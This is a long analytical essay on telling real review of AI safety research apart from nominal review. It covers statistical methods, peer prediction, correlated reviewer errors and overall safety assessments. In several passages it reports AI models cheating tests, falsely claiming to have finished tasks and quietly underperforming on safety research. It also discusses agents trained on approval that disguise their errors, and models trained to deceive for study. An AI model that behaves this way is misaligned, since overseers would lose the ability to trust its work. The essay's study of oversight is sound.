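It is positive if they tend to approve the same reports more often than their approval rates alone would produce.

Suppose a reviewer approves a share *s* of sound reports and a share *u* of unsound ones. The reviewer's average vote is 2*s* − 1 on sound reports and 2*u* − 1 on unsound ones, a difference of 2(*s* − *u*). The quantity *s* − *u* is the reviewer's discrimination. Statisticians often use balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of sound reports approved and the share of unsound reports rejected:

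*p* = ½ [*s* + (1 − *u*)], so 2*p* − 1 = *s* − *u*

Now assume that the reviewers' errors are independent given the truth. Among the sound reports, knowing that one reviewer made a mistake doesn't help anyone guess whether another did, and the same holds among the unsound reports. The covariance within each group is then zero. Across the whole batch, the votes still rise and fall together, because both reviewers approve more often when a report is sound. If a share *q* of the reports is sound, the covariance of reviewers *i* and *j* is

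*q*(1 − *q*) × 2(2*p*ᵢ − 1) × 2(2*p*ⱼ − 1) = (1 − *b*²)(2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1)

Here *b* is the class imbalance, the share of sound reports minus the share of unsound ones. It equals 2*q* − 1, so 4*q*(1 − *q*) becomes 1 − *b*².

Suppose half the reports are sound, so that *b* = 0. The covariance is 0.35 between the first and second reviewers, 0.28 between the first and third, and 0.20 between the second and third. Multiplying the first reviewer's two covariances and dividing by the remaining one cancels everybody else:

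(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (0.35 × 0.28) / 0.20 = 0.49

The first reviewer's discrimination is therefore 0.7 and her balanced accuracy is 0.85. Dividing her covariances with the other two reviewers by 0.7 gives their discriminations, 0.5 and 0.4, which correspond to balanced accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70. If each reviewer approves half the reports, the first two agree on only 67.5% of them, a rate that would reassure few managers.

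A fourth reviewer who ignores the content has a discrimination of zero, so his votes have zero covariance with everyone else's, whether he approves everything or rejects one report in five at random. In principle, then, comparing votes can expose a nominal reviewer without anyone looking at the reports.

### When the share of sound reports is unknown

An organisation rarely knows *b*, and without it the covariances determine each reviewer's discrimination only up to a shared factor. Since 1 − *b*² is never more than 1, the first reviewer's discrimination is at least 0.7. If 80% of the reports were sound, *b* would be 0.6, and the same covariances would give discriminations of 0.875, 0.625 and 0.5. The ranking would stay the same, and the fourth reviewer's discrimination would still be zero.

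Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, recover *b* from the votes of three reviewers at a time. For each report, take how far each of the three votes is from that reviewer's average, multiply the three numbers together, and average the result over all reports. When most reports are sound, this average is negative, because rejections are rare and so lie far below the reviewers' averages. Dividing it by the product of the three values from the covariances (here 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14) gives a number α, and then

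*b* = −α / √(4 + α²)

If the three-way average is −0.21, α is −1.5 and *b* is 0.6, so 80% of the reports are sound. We can then use each reviewer's overall approval rate to work out how often they approve sound and unsound reports. For example, if the first reviewer approves 80% of all reports, she must approve 97.5% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones.

This method works from votes alone, and physicists still use it. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies it to programs that search for new physics in particle collider data. But the method needs many reports. If the reviewers approve about half of the reports they see, a covariance of 0.20 estimated from 100 reports has a 95% interval of about ±0.19, so the investigator could barely tell it from zero. With 1,000 reports the interval is about ±0.06, but few organisations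 would pay three people to review the same 1,000 reports.

The covariances also can't show whether the reviewers tend to prefer sound or unsound work. Three people with discriminations of −0.7, −0.5 and −0.4, who all tend to prefer unsound work, would produce the same covariances as the original three. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most reviewers do better than chance. That assumption is safe in ordinary classification, but less safe for the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement can be systematically wrong.

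### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Reviewers who list flaws give an investigator more to compare than a yes or no. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a report, another finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that she finds about 60% of the flaws there are. If her 12 are 60% of the total, the report contains

12 × 10 / 6 = 20 flaws

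Together the reviewers found 16 different ones, so about 4 remain. By the same reasoning, the second reviewer finds about half.

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. Software engineers adopted it to decide whether they could stop inspecting a document. However, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) notes that good estimates need at least four inspectors.

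As with the covariances, the reviewers must work independently. The flaws must also be about equally easy to find, which isn't true of flaws in research reports. Suppose a report has 10 obvious flaws that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 30 subtle ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer will list 12 flaws, and about 8.4 will be on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of 17 flaws when there are 40, so the reviewers would think they had missed one or two when they had missed about 24. An unrecognised flaw of interpretation, such as labelling a feature "deception" when it responds only to stories about con artists, is likely to be among the subtle ones.

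False criticisms push the estimate the other way. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares what the paired NeurIPS committees wrote, and finds that only about 35% of one committee's criticisms also appeared in the other's reviews. If each committee made 20 criticisms of a paper and shared 7, the formula would give 57 flaws. But an AI system checked the criticisms against 101 of the papers, and among those it could clearly uphold or refute, it refuted about a third. Suppose a third of all the criticisms were wrong and the 7 shared ones were right. Each committee would then have found about 13 real flaws, and the estimate would fall from 57 to 25. (A third may be too high, because the system read the final papers, and some authors had fixed the problem by then.)

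So somebody still has to decide which criticisms are valid before counting them. Those decisions are a small answer key, though one that is easier to write than a list of every flaw in the report. The method also gives no estimate when both reviewers find nothing, because the report could be flawless or neither reviewer may have read it.

### Rewarding reports that help predict other reports

Economists have a related idea called peer prediction, which pays people for reports that help predict what others will report. The reasoning is that two people who examined the same thing will have noticed some of the same facts, while someone who hasn't looked has nothing useful to report.

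Suppose that, before seeing any reviews, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the second reviewer will reject the honesty report. The first reviewer then writes that the control score fell too, so the model may simply have forgotten facts. The forecaster raises the chance of rejection to 70%, and the second reviewer does reject the report. The first reviewer earns

log(0.70) − log(0.20) ≈ 1.25

If the first reviewer had written "nice work" on this report, as on every other report, the forecast would have stayed at 20% and the reward would have been zero.

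*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to evaluating and training language models. Several models answer a question. A separate forecaster model, which can be much weaker, estimates how probable each answer is with and without seeing one of the others. An answer's score is the total amount by which seeing it improves these predictions. In an example about a rule of legal evidence, a deceptive answer brings in a "mind-reading specialist". Seeing that answer made the forecaster worse at predicting an honest one, so the deceptive model lost 16.4 points.

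They prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. This means that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. When beliefs differ, the result holds approximately if the pool of participants and forecasters is large and varied.

To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to deceive, which cut its accuracy from 50.8% to as little as 34.2%. Training it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones then raised its accuracy to about 43%, even though the forecaster had only 135 million parameters. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked less well, and such judges did worse than guessing at recognising deceptive models five to twenty times their size.

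The results are weaker for the kind of work where this method would help most. Across topics, average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation for general knowledge was negative (−0.56). For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with the best forecaster and −0.16 with the largest. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are bound to be low, which may explain why the best forecaster's correlation is small but not why the largest forecaster's is negative.

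Their guarantee also holds only when a single participant deceives. In an experiment with four participants, the scores favoured honesty when one deceived, but favoured deception when two or three did. Scores from a much weaker forecaster still mostly favoured honesty, but the results were mixed when three of the four deceived.

### Asking whether two reviews have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, simplify the measurement. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both came from the same source, for instance whether two reviews are of the same paper. Some pairs do and some don't, and the score is

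share of real pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs recognised − 1

This measure has the same form as discrimination. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero on discrimination, and any pair of reviewers whose reviews could apply to any paper would score zero on this measure.

A theorem called the data processing inequality protects the measure against cheating, because nobody can increase the information their report shares with a colleague's merely by reworking what they already have. Robertson and Koyejo tried four attacks on summaries of online posts, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or adding meaningless padding. They measured how often a pair of faithful summaries outscored a pair in which one was manipulated or lazy, where 50% is chance. Under attack, the rate was 71% to 76% for their measure and 54% to 67% for a language model that judged quality directly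 and could see the original post.

Those attacks are crude, and the theorem doesn't cover a reviewer who copies in as many details from the paper as possible. The copied details would increase the overlap with other reviews without making the verdict depend on anything, but the researchers did not test this. On simulated peer reviews, their measure scored only 54%, which they attribute to how much a short review leaves out. On average, the measure still separated good-faith reviews from bad ones, while a quality judge that couldn't see the paper scored the bad ones higher. It gave 0.91 to reviews that misdescribed a paper's methods and 0.38 to real reviews by people.

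Robertson and Koyejo say they measure information shared with peers, not correctness. A reviewer who notices something important that everyone else missed may get no credit for it.

### When reviewers share a mistake

The calculation with three reviewers depends on their errors being independent. Suppose instead that all three approve any report they find fluent. Half the reports are fluent, fluency is unrelated to soundness, and the reviewers recognise fluent writing with balanced accuracies of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70. Their covariances will be 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20, as before. The investigator will conclude that the first reviewer judges soundness correctly 85% of the time, although that figure is her accuracy at recognising fluent writing.

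The method's results get worse if a careful reviewer joins them. She reads the evidence, ignores the prose and has a discrimination of 0.7. Her covariance with each of the others is zero, so the method labels the only real reviewer as nominal.

With more reviewers, the investigator can at least see that something is wrong. Parisi and colleagues analysed what happens when a "cartel" of voters aims at a target other than the truth. Suppose two reviewers follow the evidence and two follow fluency, each with a discrimination of 0.7 for their own target. The covariance is 0.49 within each pair and zero between the pairs. This would be impossible if all four were judging the same thing, because reviewers who each correlated with someone would then all correlate with one another. The investigator learns that the reviewers are using two standards, but not which one is soundness. Parisi and colleagues'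 method can handle a small cartel because it relies on the larger group, but here the groups are the same size.

Independence can also fail in a way that makes good reviewers look useless. Suppose 80% of reports are sound, 10% have faulty statistics and 10% have a faulty interpretation. One reviewer rejects exactly the reports with faulty statistics, and another rejects exactly those with a faulty interpretation. Each has a discrimination of 0.5, and together they catch every faulty report. But they never reject the same report, so their covariance is −0.04. An organisation that dismissed reviewers for disagreeing with their colleagues would lose a useful reviewer.

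*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if reviewers' votes are not assumed to be independent, the share of true cases could be anything from 0% to 100%. Any pattern of votes might be equally common among sound and unsound reports, in which case it would not help tell them apart. Assuming that reviewers approve sound reports *at least* as often as unsound ones doesn't solve this, because the two rates could still be equal.

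Shared errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average error rate is only as precise as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. Three people whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 1.5. AI reviewers have the same problem: Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate that ten language models acting as judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

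Disagreement between reviewers is more dependable evidence about their accuracy than agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely correct, while complete agreement rules out nothing. If two reviewers disagree on 30 of 100 reports, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one made 15 or more mistakes. An organisation that requires 90% accuracy then knows that at least one reviewer fell short, however their errors are related. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm that never goes off falsely. However, the alarm can't identify which reviewer fell short, it never goes off if both reviewers approve everything, and it assumes that every report has a right verdict.

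### Agreeing on whatever is cheapest

So far the reviewers have shared a mistake by accident. If an organisation rewards agreement, it gives them a reason to share one.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this with students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is or whether it has many grammatical errors. If all the students grade by grammar, they will agree almost perfectly. They don't need to conspire, since a student who expects the others to grade by grammar does best by doing the same.

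More sophisticated forms of peer prediction try to make honest reports earn the highest reward, for example by giving less credit for agreement that was likely anyway. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on participants' reports can guarantee this without advance knowledge of how their observations are related. Such a scheme cannot distinguish the information it is supposed to collect from any other information the participants share. When careful reading takes effort and a glance takes none, there are always situations in which everyone would be better off if they all glanced.

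They recommend checking some reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. Reviewers earn a reward for matching the evaluator on the reports that get checked, and a flat payment for the rest. Careful reading pays if

chance of a check × extra reward from reading ≥ cost of reading

Suppose the trusted evaluator is always right, a reviewer who reads the report matches the evaluator 85% of the time, and one who skims it matches 60% of the time. On each checked report, a reviewer gets 20 points for a match, and the effort of reading any report is equivalent to losing 1 point. Reading adds an average of 20 × 0.25 = 5 points per checked report, so checking one report in five is enough to offset the effort.

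Rewarding agreement with colleagues on the other four reports makes things worse. If all the colleagues skim and always agree with each other, a reviewer who starts to read will match them only 57% of the time, assuming her errors are independent of theirs, and will lose 8.6 points on average for each unchecked report. The organisation would then have to check about 71% of reports, rather than 20%, before she earned more by reading than by skimming. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, none of the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they know of needs fewer checks than the flat payment does.

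Reviewers of safety research usually earn salaries rather than points, but they can still benefit from agreeing with each other. A reviewer who repeatedly objects to reports that colleagues have approved may get a reputation for being difficult.

### Different methods and occasional expert checks

One remedy is to choose reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes. For the honesty report, one person could read the report as usual. Another could get the scores, a sample of answers and the proposed conclusion, but none of the prose, so that fluent writing can't influence the verdict. A third could regrade the answers by hand without knowing what the report concludes. If all three approve, a shared taste for good writing can't explain their agreement. None of them should see the others' verdicts before giving their own.

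A more varied panel doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker AI judges to six of the strongest. The effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just three of the strong judges reached 93.3%. Independence matters more for comparing reviewers than for getting the best verdict.

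Statistical corrections can help when somebody suspects what the shared influence is. *CARE* (2026) combines AI judges' scores using a model that includes hidden influences as well as quality, then checks whether those influences match features such as length or style. An organisation could do a simple version by comparing only reports that are about equally fluent. If two reviewers' votes are no longer related within such a group, fluency was probably the shared influence.

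Occasional expert checks are more powerful because votes alone don't show which reviewers are judging soundness. If experts mark 20 of the shared reports, half of which are sound, each of the two reviewers who follow the evidence should agree with the experts on about 17, and each of the two who follow fluency on about 10. That difference is usually enough to show which pair is judging soundness, and the organisation can then learn more from that pair's votes on hundreds of unmarked reports.

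Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show how such checks limit the share of sound reports even when errors are correlated in unknown ways. Suppose the checks establish that a reviewer approves at least 90% of sound reports and rejects at least 60% of unsound ones, and the reviewer approves 82% of a new batch. The share of that batch that is sound must then be between

(0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.60 = 70% and 0.82 / 0.90 ≈ 91%

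This is a wide range, but without the checks it would be 0% to 100%. The new reports must resemble the checked ones, so the organisation should randomly select which reports to check rather than pick those that experts find easy to settle.

The experts must also be free of the mistake they are supposed to reveal. Gao and colleagues assume that their trusted evaluators are noisy but unbiased, which is reasonable for a teaching assistant marking essays. But if the experts share a blind spot with some of the reviewers, more checking will make the organisation more confident in those reviewers.

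## Reviewing alignment claims and overall safety assessments

Researchers combine many individual reports, such as those about a feature or an honesty score, into an overall safety assessment. The developer uses this assessment, rather than any single report, to decide whether to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent that contributed to it was trying to help.

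They imagine a series of models in which each generation of agents, together with human researchers, studies the next and estimates

P(the next model is not scheming | the evidence)

If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor. One bad estimate could therefore corrupt all the later ones.

The argument deliberately leaves sabotage out. This is generous to the agents, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. Without sabotage, the argument needs four premises:

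1. Researchers can't measure a powerful model's safety directly, so they measure proxies.
2. Somebody has to judge how relevant each proxy is to safety, and human judgement on such fuzzy questions is systematically flawed.
3. Agents learn to produce work that people approve of, so the errors left in it are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
4. The failures that would reveal these errors are too dangerous to allow.

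If all four hold, an assessment can survive extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong.

### What proxies leave open

The premise about proxies is hard to dispute for any model that could do serious damage, but the problem may be less vague than it sounds. Engineers who verify self-driving cars list the situations that matter and record which ones their tests have covered. An alignment team could do the same with kinds of request, available tools and chances to escape notice, and a reviewer could then object to a specific gap. However, covering every situation on the list doesn't help much if the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

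Proxies may also get worse as agents take over more of the work. People now write most of the measures, and agents optimise against them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to write their own measures eventually, and a subtle flaw in one measure would carry over into every study that used that measure.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Flawed judgement would matter less if people could recognise good alignment research much more easily than they can produce it. Jan Leike argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research, and he makes the same claim about academic research in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A digital signature is the clearest example, because creating one requires a secret key but anyone can verify it.

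John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took the opposite view in a comment on Leike's proposal *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argues that a system searching for research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

A small calculation shows what separates the two positions. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound draft, catches 90% of visible errors and catches 10% of hidden ones. Developers then train the agent on the reviewer's verdicts until it almost never submits a visible error. It might do this by fixing its mistakes or by disguising them:

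| Per 100 drafts | Before training | Agent fixes visible errors | Agent disguises visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 79 | 60 |
| Visible error | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden error | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Approved | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| Share of approved drafts that are unsound | 25% | 19% | 37% |
| Reviewer's discrimination | 50 points | 14 points | 12 points |

Leike's optimism fits the agent that fixes its errors, because the approved work improves, while Wentworth's worry fits the agent that disguises them. The two agents' approval rates, 97% and 95%, are so close that they barely help tell the agents apart.

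In both cases, the reviewer's ability to tell good drafts from bad ones collapses, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. The errors that used to set bad drafts apart are gone, and the reviewer doesn't notice the ones that remain. A team that measured its reviewers before training an agent on their verdicts would need to measure them again afterwards.

Which column is closer to reality probably depends on the field. A false step in a proof is hard to hide from a competent reader, but a weak argument that a small test model resembles the model a company wants to release is much easier to make persuasive. Alignment research includes both kinds of work.

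Another reply to Wentworth is that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because nobody could convince a developer to adopt their best ideas. That is a fair point, but human researchers haven't been through thousands of rounds of training on reviewers' approval. They do write to please referees, but with much less practice than an AI trained that way.

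Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures that suggest models will seek approval when honest success is impossible. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The companies caught these cases, so the figures are evidence that models tend to cheat or misreport, but they don't measure how many errors go undetected. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, but this is one commentator's impression.

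### Which mistakes experiments can correct

The premise about missing failures is too strong for much of alignment research. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. They mostly have to evaluate conceptual research by thinking about it, as in philosophy or futurism, which have a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress.

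Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science. Researchers can train a small model to deceive, try a method for detecting the deception, and find out within days that it doesn't work. The failure hurts nobody, and a later paper can correct the mistake. He also hopes that agents can do huge amounts of this testable work, including experiments on how to supervise agents, and that the results will make less testable research easier to evaluate.

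But an overall safety assessment needs at least one step that these experiments can't test. One example, from frmsaul's (2026) *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a forum post on measuring safety research, is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Results on existing models bear on that question but don't settle it. Carlsmith adds that a team can usually try again if a mistake ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but might not be able to after a mistake in the case for releasing a dangerous model.

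So the premise is false of most individual experiments and roughly true of the inference from all of them to the next model.

### Judging the work and judging where it came from

A reviewer who can't fully check a piece of work may look at how it was produced. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and calls examining the work itself output-focused evaluation. For a string theory textbook, output-focused evaluation would mean working through the claims, while process-focused evaluation would mean asking about the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

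Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence. In another example, a manager's code review is thorough enough to catch accidental bugs but not bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden, so the manager also needs some reason to trust the employee.

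When a person misreads an experiment, the mistake often leaves other traces in the report, such as a total that doesn't match the table. An agent trained on approval may have learned to remove those traces without understanding the experiment any better. A consistent report is therefore weaker evidence of a correct reading when it comes from such an agent than when it comes from a person, even if a reviewer reads both with equal care.

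Approving a report only because a trusted agent wrote it is nominal review, but it may still be a sensible decision. Its justification is then whatever tests the agent passed to earn that trust, and somebody has to review those tests.

Such tests try to show how an agent's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on the easiest physics problems, testing it on harder ones, and treating the result as evidence about the hardest, which nobody can mark. Bowkis and colleagues object that the last step can't be measured directly. An agent might be right 95% of the time on checkable reports, but that doesn't guarantee it will be as accurate on uncheckable ones.

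Joshua Clymer is more hopeful. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), he proposes grading agents on how they reason, for example on how they respond to evidence and whether they notice important uncertainties. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that they improve the agents' reasoning without choosing its conclusions. Developers would then ask a group of these agents questions such as whether to deploy a model. To check the training, developers could withhold research from 2020 onwards and see whether the agents rediscover it.

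Clymer's plan only requires the agents to reach better conclusions than people would, so it can work even if the agents keep a few biases. He concedes that it fails if the agents care more about winning approval than about getting the answer right, and that telling such agents apart from ones that care more about the answer is an unsolved problem.

Critics in the comments pressed Clymer on that concession. One pointed out that agents trained to look well-behaved will look well-behaved whether or not they are. The same critic said that Clymer had misunderstood the complaint about "slop", which means subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work, and added that finding a language model's mistakes in mathematics can take longer than doing the mathematics from scratch. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them if human graders could recognise such mistakes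 during training. Graders cannot do this for mistakes that people systematically miss.

Rediscovering withheld research would be impressive evidence all the same, though only about questions that somebody has since answered.

### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

Careful review of every paper can still leave the overall assessment unreviewed. Take ten papers that each report a favourable result about a new model. Each result had a probability of 0.8 of appearing if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't, so it is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, their ratios multiply:

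2¹⁰ = 1,024

Starting from even odds, the model now has a 99.9% chance of being safe.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which ten papers all depend on the same theory, that a model's behaviour comes from a character it has learned to play. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, each favourable result would appear with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. Then

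P(ten favourable results | safe) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

P(ten favourable results | not safe) = 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.032

The odds are only about 3.3 to 1, and the chance that the model is safe is 77%.

Ten reviewers could have checked these papers without making a mistake. They could even have required each paper to allow for the doubtful assumption, which would reduce its ratio from 2 to 0.8/0.52, or about 1.54. Multiplying the ten corrected ratios gives 74 to 1, which is still far too high. The error is in multiplying the ratios, which none of the ten papers does.

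Further papers of the same kind would add almost no evidence. With a 30% chance that the assumption is false, the odds cannot exceed 1/0.3, so another ninety favourable results would raise them only from 3.326 to 3.333. If investigating the assumption instead reduced the chance that it is false to 5%, the ten existing papers would give odds of about 20 to 1.

Readers who know that agents produce sloppy work may treat each paper as weak evidence, but this doesn't protect them from false confidence when there are many papers. With only a few, it seems to work, and the main harm is slower progress. A reader who starts at even odds and lets each paper shift them by only 1.2 to 1 will be at about 6 to 1 after ten papers and about 83 million to 1 after a hundred. Agents can easily write a hundred papers, so the discount has to apply to all the papers that share an assumption, taken together.

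Some shared causes are easy to find, such as an interpretability technique that two papers both use. Others come from the agents themselves, which may have the same weights and training data, or from blind spots that reviewers share. Checking the papers in pairs isn't enough, because three papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads and whether they match, any two of these facts are independent, but any two determine the third.

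The connections between papers can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). If the next model can, the conclusions that rest on this assumption will all fail at once.

Bowkis and colleagues mention several partial remedies. Safety engineers sometimes draw the dependencies between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities, which at least shows reviewers the assumptions. An agent could select a few key papers from the collection, but the assessment would then depend on its selection. An agent could also run a few new studies designed to capture the whole collection's findings, and a second agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from those studies alone. People could review that few studies properly, but if the collection were mistaken, new studies that predicted its conclusions perfectly would contain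 the same mistake.

### Taking the shared assumption away

An organisation can check whether anybody has reviewed the combination by asking the person who signed the assessment which shared assumption matters most, and what the estimate would be if that assumption were false. In the ten-paper example, the second answer should be 50%, the reviewer's starting estimate, because the papers would then provide no evidence.

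Her answers also have to fit together. Let *f* be her probability, having seen the results, that the assumption is false. Her overall estimate that the model is safe must equal

*f* × (estimate if the assumption is false) + (1 − *f*) × (estimate if it is true)

In the example, *f* has risen from 30% to 46% because ten favourable results out of ten are some evidence that the tests can't produce any other result. The formula gives 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.999, which is the 77% from before.

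A reviewer might sign an assessment that puts the chance of safety at 99% but, when asked, give a 20% chance that the main assumption is false and a 60% chance of safety if it is. Even if she were certain of safety whenever the assumption is true, her overall estimate could be at most 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 92%. The organisation can tell that her answers contradict the 99% figure without knowing anything about the model. She may never have considered the assumption, or she may just not be used to working with probabilities, so the contradiction is a reason to talk to her before drawing conclusions.

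Consistent answers are weaker evidence, since a reviewer can be coached for these questions too. The most important assumption may also be one that nobody has noticed, in which case careful and careless reviewers alike will omit it.

A swap test checks whether reviewers account for overlap between studies, without relying on what they report about their own reasoning. The investigator prepares two versions of an assessment, each with ten equally strong studies. In one version, all ten studies use the same honesty test, and in the other, they use ten unrelated measures. Reviewers who see the shared test should be clearly less confident. If both groups give the same estimate, the overlap isn't affecting their verdicts, however closely they read the individual studies.

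### When experts' agreement stands in for an answer

Nobody can mark most of these judgements right or wrong, so researchers sometimes use expert agreement as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals, to find out whether AI models could tell which of two proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

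Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion and the filter for confidence raised agreement to 68%, and it was an estimated 77% on the final 92 pairs. The estimate is rough because the two proposals in a pair often had different reviewers. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

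The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

The human figure also calls for some caution. Researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, which is very little time to judge a plan for months of research. According to Baig and colleagues, 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The models had no colleagues to consult, so a fairer summary would be that models working alone did worse than people who had briefly talked the proposals over.

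Models look much better when they are scored on the results of experiments rather than on agreement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI systems eight open-ended research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. To reach the same result, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute for experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). Scoring is not the only difference between the tasks, since a model in TasteVal sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next. Still, the contrast suggests that a low score on agreement does not prove poor research judgement.

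The 77% agreement rate is also weak evidence of how accurate the researchers are. If one proposal in every pair is better, two people who agree on 77% of the pairs could average anywhere from 11.5% accuracy (if they are wrong whenever they agree) to 88.5% (if they are right whenever they agree). Only outside evidence that these researchers usually judge well makes the lower end implausible.

A model that judged proposals better than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with their mistaken labels. If the researchers' labels were right 85% of the time, a model that always chose the better proposal would score 85%, while one that matched the labels, including the mistakes, would score higher.

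In 21% of the disagreements, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In another 23%, they had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments might eventually settle the second kind of disagreement, but there may be no correct way to weigh novelty against importance.

A model's agreement with experts can reasonably substitute for a colleague's opinion. For example, a laboratory choosing between twenty proposals could save some reading by using a model that predicts its senior researchers' preferences. But agreement doesn't show that an alignment claim is sound, because researchers may all accept the same bad argument. It is also imperfect evidence that a reviewer engaged with the work. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' past choices, the models often just looked up which techniques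 each researcher tended to prefer. A model can match an expert's verdict that way without assessing the proposal's reasoning.

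## When AI systems do part of the reviewing

An AI system may have done all the reading behind a human approval. Suppose an AI reviewer reads every honesty report, including the logs, and a person signs whatever it clears. If the control score had fallen, the AI reviewer would have objected and the person would not have signed. The outcome depends on the evidence, so the review as a whole is real. But the signature adds nothing to the AI's verdict, so the organisation's records show two reviewers when only one reviewed the report.

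The useful quantity is therefore the person's discrimination among reports that the AI has already approved:

P(person approves | sound, AI approves) − P(person approves | unsound, AI approves)

Take 1,000 conclusions, of which 800 are sound, and an AI reviewer that approves 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. It passes on 720 sound conclusions and 80 unsound ones. Three people might then treat them as follows:

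| Person | Sound, approved (of 720) | Unsound, approved (of 80) | Share of approved that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything the AI clears | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Reads independently, as well as reviewer A | 684 | 24 | 97% |
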